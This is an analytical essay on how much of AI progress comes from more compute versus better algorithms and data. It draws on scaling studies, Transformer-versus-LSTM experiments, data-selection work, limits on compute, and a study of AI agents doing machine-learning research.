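Scaling here includes training on more text. In the step from a 2012 network to GPT-3, a large language model, bigger networks were credited with 49% of the progress, more text with 32%, and greater efficiency with 19%. Counting both text and efficiency as human contributions splits the credit almost evenly between people and computation, although processing the extra text also takes compute. Some of the 19% may also come from better text, because the method can't show whether a model learned more from each sentence because the algorithm was better or because the sentences were more useful.

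Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, found that growth in computing power explained between 49% and 94% of the improvement in chess, Go, weather forecasting, protein folding and oil exploration. Steady progress required exponential growth in computing power. These percentages measure how closely performance followed computing power, so they would include some of the effect of good ideas if those ideas arrived steadily over the same years.

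Researchers have made similar estimates for other kinds of progress. Erdil and Besiroglu studied image classification in 2022 with the method that Ho and colleagues later adapted. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) divided the time that professionals save by using newer language models between compute and algorithms. It attributed everything that compute did not explain to algorithms, including the effect of users' growing skill.

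| Study | What improved | Share credited to compute |
|---|---|---|
| Thompson, Ge and Manso | Two games and three practical fields | 49–94% |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Image classification | 30–55%, plus 10–30% for more data |
| Ho and colleagues | Predicting text | 60–95%, including more text |
| *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* | Time saved on professional tasks | 56% |

None of these studies compares built-in knowledge with general methods. A weather model consists largely of physical laws that people wrote down as equations, and extra compute lets it solve them on a finer grid. Halving the grid spacing in three dimensions, along with the time step, takes 16 times as much calculation. Weather forecasting is therefore a success for both computation and built-in knowledge. In language modelling, many of the human ideas are about how to learn and contain very little knowledge of language.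 Sutton's view could therefore be consistent with either compute or algorithms accounting for a large share of the progress.

### Ideas that pay only at large scale

The formula that Ho and colleagues used assumes that a better algorithm saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. Suppose instead that an old design has an error of 0.60 × C^−0.2 and a new one has an error of 0.60 × C^−0.3, where C is the amount of compute. At 1 unit of compute they are equally good. To match the new design at 100 units, the old one would need 10 times as much compute, and to match it at 10,000 units, 100 times as much, even though the new design has not changed.

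Suppose a developer adopts the new design and increases compute from 1 unit to 10,000. The error falls from 0.60 to about 0.04. The design gets no credit if we count its effect first, because it makes no difference at 1 unit, and a tenth of the credit if we count it last. Yet without the design, the developer would have needed 100 times as much compute to reach the same error. No way of sharing the credit describes this well, because the design and the compute are each worth much more in combination.

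Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found evidence that language models developed in this way. They trained small models, removing or replacing one component at a time, and measured how much more compute each change required. Most individual improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Together, all the improvements they tested, including the change to the Transformer, reduced it by a factor of 7.9, compared with the 21.7 they would get by multiplying the separate savings.

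They then trained Transformers and LSTMs, the older networks that read text one word at a time, at a range of sizes. The Transformer's advantage grew with scale. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. They extrapolated to 1.3 × 10²² operations, roughly the budget of a typical notable model in 2023, and estimated the following savings.

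| Change | Compute saved at 2023 scale |
|---|---|
| From LSTMs to Transformers | 352 times |
| Better balance between model size and amount of text | 3.7 times |
| All the other improvements they counted | 2.6 times |
| Total | about 3,360 times |

Two ideas account for 88% of the total improvement, measured on a logarithmic scale. At a small budget of 10¹⁶ operations, all the improvements together would have reduced the computation needed by a factor of only about 20. Moore's law alone would have increased that budget 32-fold over ten years.

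The extrapolation is very large, since the biggest network in these experiments had 29 million parameters and GPT-3 had 175 billion. Gundlach and colleagues warn that better settings for the LSTM could narrow the gap, and that few people have looked for them. When the researchers changed the difference between the two slopes by 25% in either direction, the two ideas still accounted for most of the logarithmic gain.

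Their results also show that the measured speed of progress depends on the model used for comparison. Compared with LSTMs, a series of ever-larger modern Transformers seems to become 63% more efficient each year. Compared with ordinary Transformers, the same series stays twice as efficient, so it shows no growth in efficiency. Epoch AI cautions in *The least understood driver of AI progress* that changing some of the assumptions behind such estimates can alter them by almost a factor of ten.

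The Transformer is a very good example of Sutton's claim. People invented it, it contains little knowledge of any one task, and it becomes more valuable as compute grows. Gundlach and colleagues add that an idea like this may look unimpressive in a small experiment. A university group with four GPUs could therefore discover the next such idea and discard it.

### Better data

Some of the apparent progress in algorithms may be progress in choosing data, as Beren (2025) argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* reports an experiment from September 2026 that separates the two. Dwarkesh Patel and a co-author took a published training recipe and a public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025. They trained small models on combinations of recipes and collections, then scored them on ten sets of fairly easy questions.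 Switching from the 2019 text to the 2025 text cut the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, and switching from the 2019 recipe to the 2025 recipe cut it by a factor of 3.7.

The two savings would multiply to a 44-fold saving if they were fully independent. But the measured gain from changing both was 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years. As in the experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, improvements that looked large separately overlapped when combined.

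The size of the data effect also depends on the test. Models trained on the Pile, a diverse collection including computer code, patents and legal opinions, did worse on these questions than models trained on the 2019 text, but they might have done better on questions about code or law. Small models may benefit more than large ones from careful selection because they have less room for useless text. Patel and his co-author also note that many improvements to the recipe matter mainly because they keep very large training runs from failing, which a small experiment can't measure.

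Choosing data is human work, as Brooks would point out, but a growing part of it is automated. The 2019 collection consisted of web pages that enough users of Reddit, a discussion site, had recommended. Developers of recent collections train a classifier to predict which pages will improve a model. This replaces human judgment of each page with a learned one, as Sutton would advise.

### Whether compute will keep growing

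Sutton's argument and many of the gains from algorithms depend on compute continuing to grow. His argument also treats computation as equally available to every method. Sara Hooker disputes this in *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), arguing that a research idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software. Neural networks, for example, needed GPUs, a kind of chip that companies had developed for video games. In 2012 Google researchers used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that learned to recognise cats. A year later another group did comparable work with two ordinary processor cores and four GPUs.

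A method can therefore lose because nobody has built the right machine for it, and the historical record can't show how it would have done with one. This makes it harder to conclude from the success of computation that the most general method won. The advantage of today's methods may also be self-reinforcing, since chip companies now design their products around them.

In *On the Slow Death of Scaling* (2025), Hooker argues that extra training compute has become a less reliable way to improve models. She points to small models that outperform much larger ones from a year or so earlier, such as Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters against Falcon with 180 billion. The difference in training compute is smaller than the difference in parameters, because Llama 3 trained on about four times as much text. By the formula 6 × parameters × training tokens, it used roughly a fifth of Falcon's compute.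 Better methods and data let Llama 3 do more with less compute, but its larger versions performed better still, so the example doesn't show that scaling has stopped working.

Returns to scale diminish. *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (2026) uses an exponent of 0.063 for how fast a model's avoidable prediction error falls as compute grows. Halving that error would then take about 60,000 times as much compute, which would take almost seven years to reach if compute at the frontier kept growing fivefold a year, as it has recently. But a small reduction in prediction error can greatly improve what a model can do, so progress may feel much faster than this.

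Text may run short sooner. If compute grows fivefold a year and developers increase model size and training text in proportion, they need about 2.2 times as much text each year. A developer that had already used a tenth of all suitable text would then run out in less than three years. Developers can repeat text, generate more, or move compute to reinforcement learning. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) concludes that data shortages would slow rapid AI-driven progress but not stop it.

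The supply of chips sets another limit. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) estimated that AI chips took up about 15% of chip factories' capacity, so their share could double fewer than three times before the industry had to build more factories. It predicted that growth in training compute would slow around 2029, because of either limited factory capacity or a lack of investment.

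In the chess model, the general method takes the lead after 2.9 years if compute keeps growing at the frontier's rate. If spending stops growing after two years, so that only falling prices add compute after that, the crossover comes after about 5.5 years. Built-in knowledge would remain the better choice for an extra two and a half years, and anyone who had dropped it in anticipation of more compute would have done so too early.

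Gundlach and colleagues also conclude that if the best ideas help only at large scale, a limit on compute would make it harder to benefit from new ideas, or even to recognise them. Forecasters who add a steady rate of progress in algorithms to a separate forecast for compute would then be too optimistic.

### AI systems that do research

AI systems can increasingly do research themselves, which makes it harder to separate the contribution of computation from that of ideas. A laboratory can use compute to run agents that propose new training methods, test them and keep the ones that work. In Sutton's terms this is a search over methods, and it would make the supply of ideas grow with compute.

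Such agents can also use built-in knowledge from papers and code that people select for them. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Designs AI*, tested whether this helps by giving six agents six machine-learning tasks, such as identifying bird species in photographs and forecasting the weather. Each agent did each task once with a prepared set of human papers and code and once without. It had up to 24 hours on one older GPU and could submit up to ten solutions.

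Human references improved the best result in 20 of the 36 comparisons, made it worse in 15 and left it unchanged in one. If the references made no difference, chance would produce a split at least this uneven about half the time. Five of the six agents did better with references when classifying research papers by their citation links, but four of the six did worse on one of the forecasting tasks.

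This experiment is a poor test of whether human knowledge is useful, because the agents opened only 5.4% of the references and, in 28 of the 36 runs, consulted none of the three best ones for the task. The agents had also learned a great deal about machine learning from human text before the experiment began, so they had human knowledge even in the runs without references.

That knowledge is visible in the agents' designs. Yang and colleagues described each method as a series of choices, such as which kind of network it uses and how it combines predictions. Among the agents' solutions, 45% made the same choices as an existing human method, and another 28% differed in only one choice. Only 3.2% fell outside the range of designs the researchers had derived from human work, and none of those ranked in the top quarter for its task. In 10 of the 72 runs, an agent matched or beat the best human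 result, and in all 10 its best method averaged or combined several predictions.

Recombining known ideas can still lead to progress, and most human papers do much the same. The agents in this study also used models that are no longer the strongest, with far less compute than a laboratory would provide. But the study suggests that such agents depend on the human ideas in their training data, much as early language models depended on human text. They would need to learn from their own experiments to go beyond those ideas.

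Some research seems well suited to automation. Dwarkesh Podcast mentions a suggestion by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt that automated researchers could have found many of the past improvements in training data by training models on different selections and comparing them. Ideas that help only at large scale are harder to test this way. A thousand cheap agents could propose a thousand new network designs, but somebody would still have to pay for the large training runs that show which one is as big an advance as the Transformer was.
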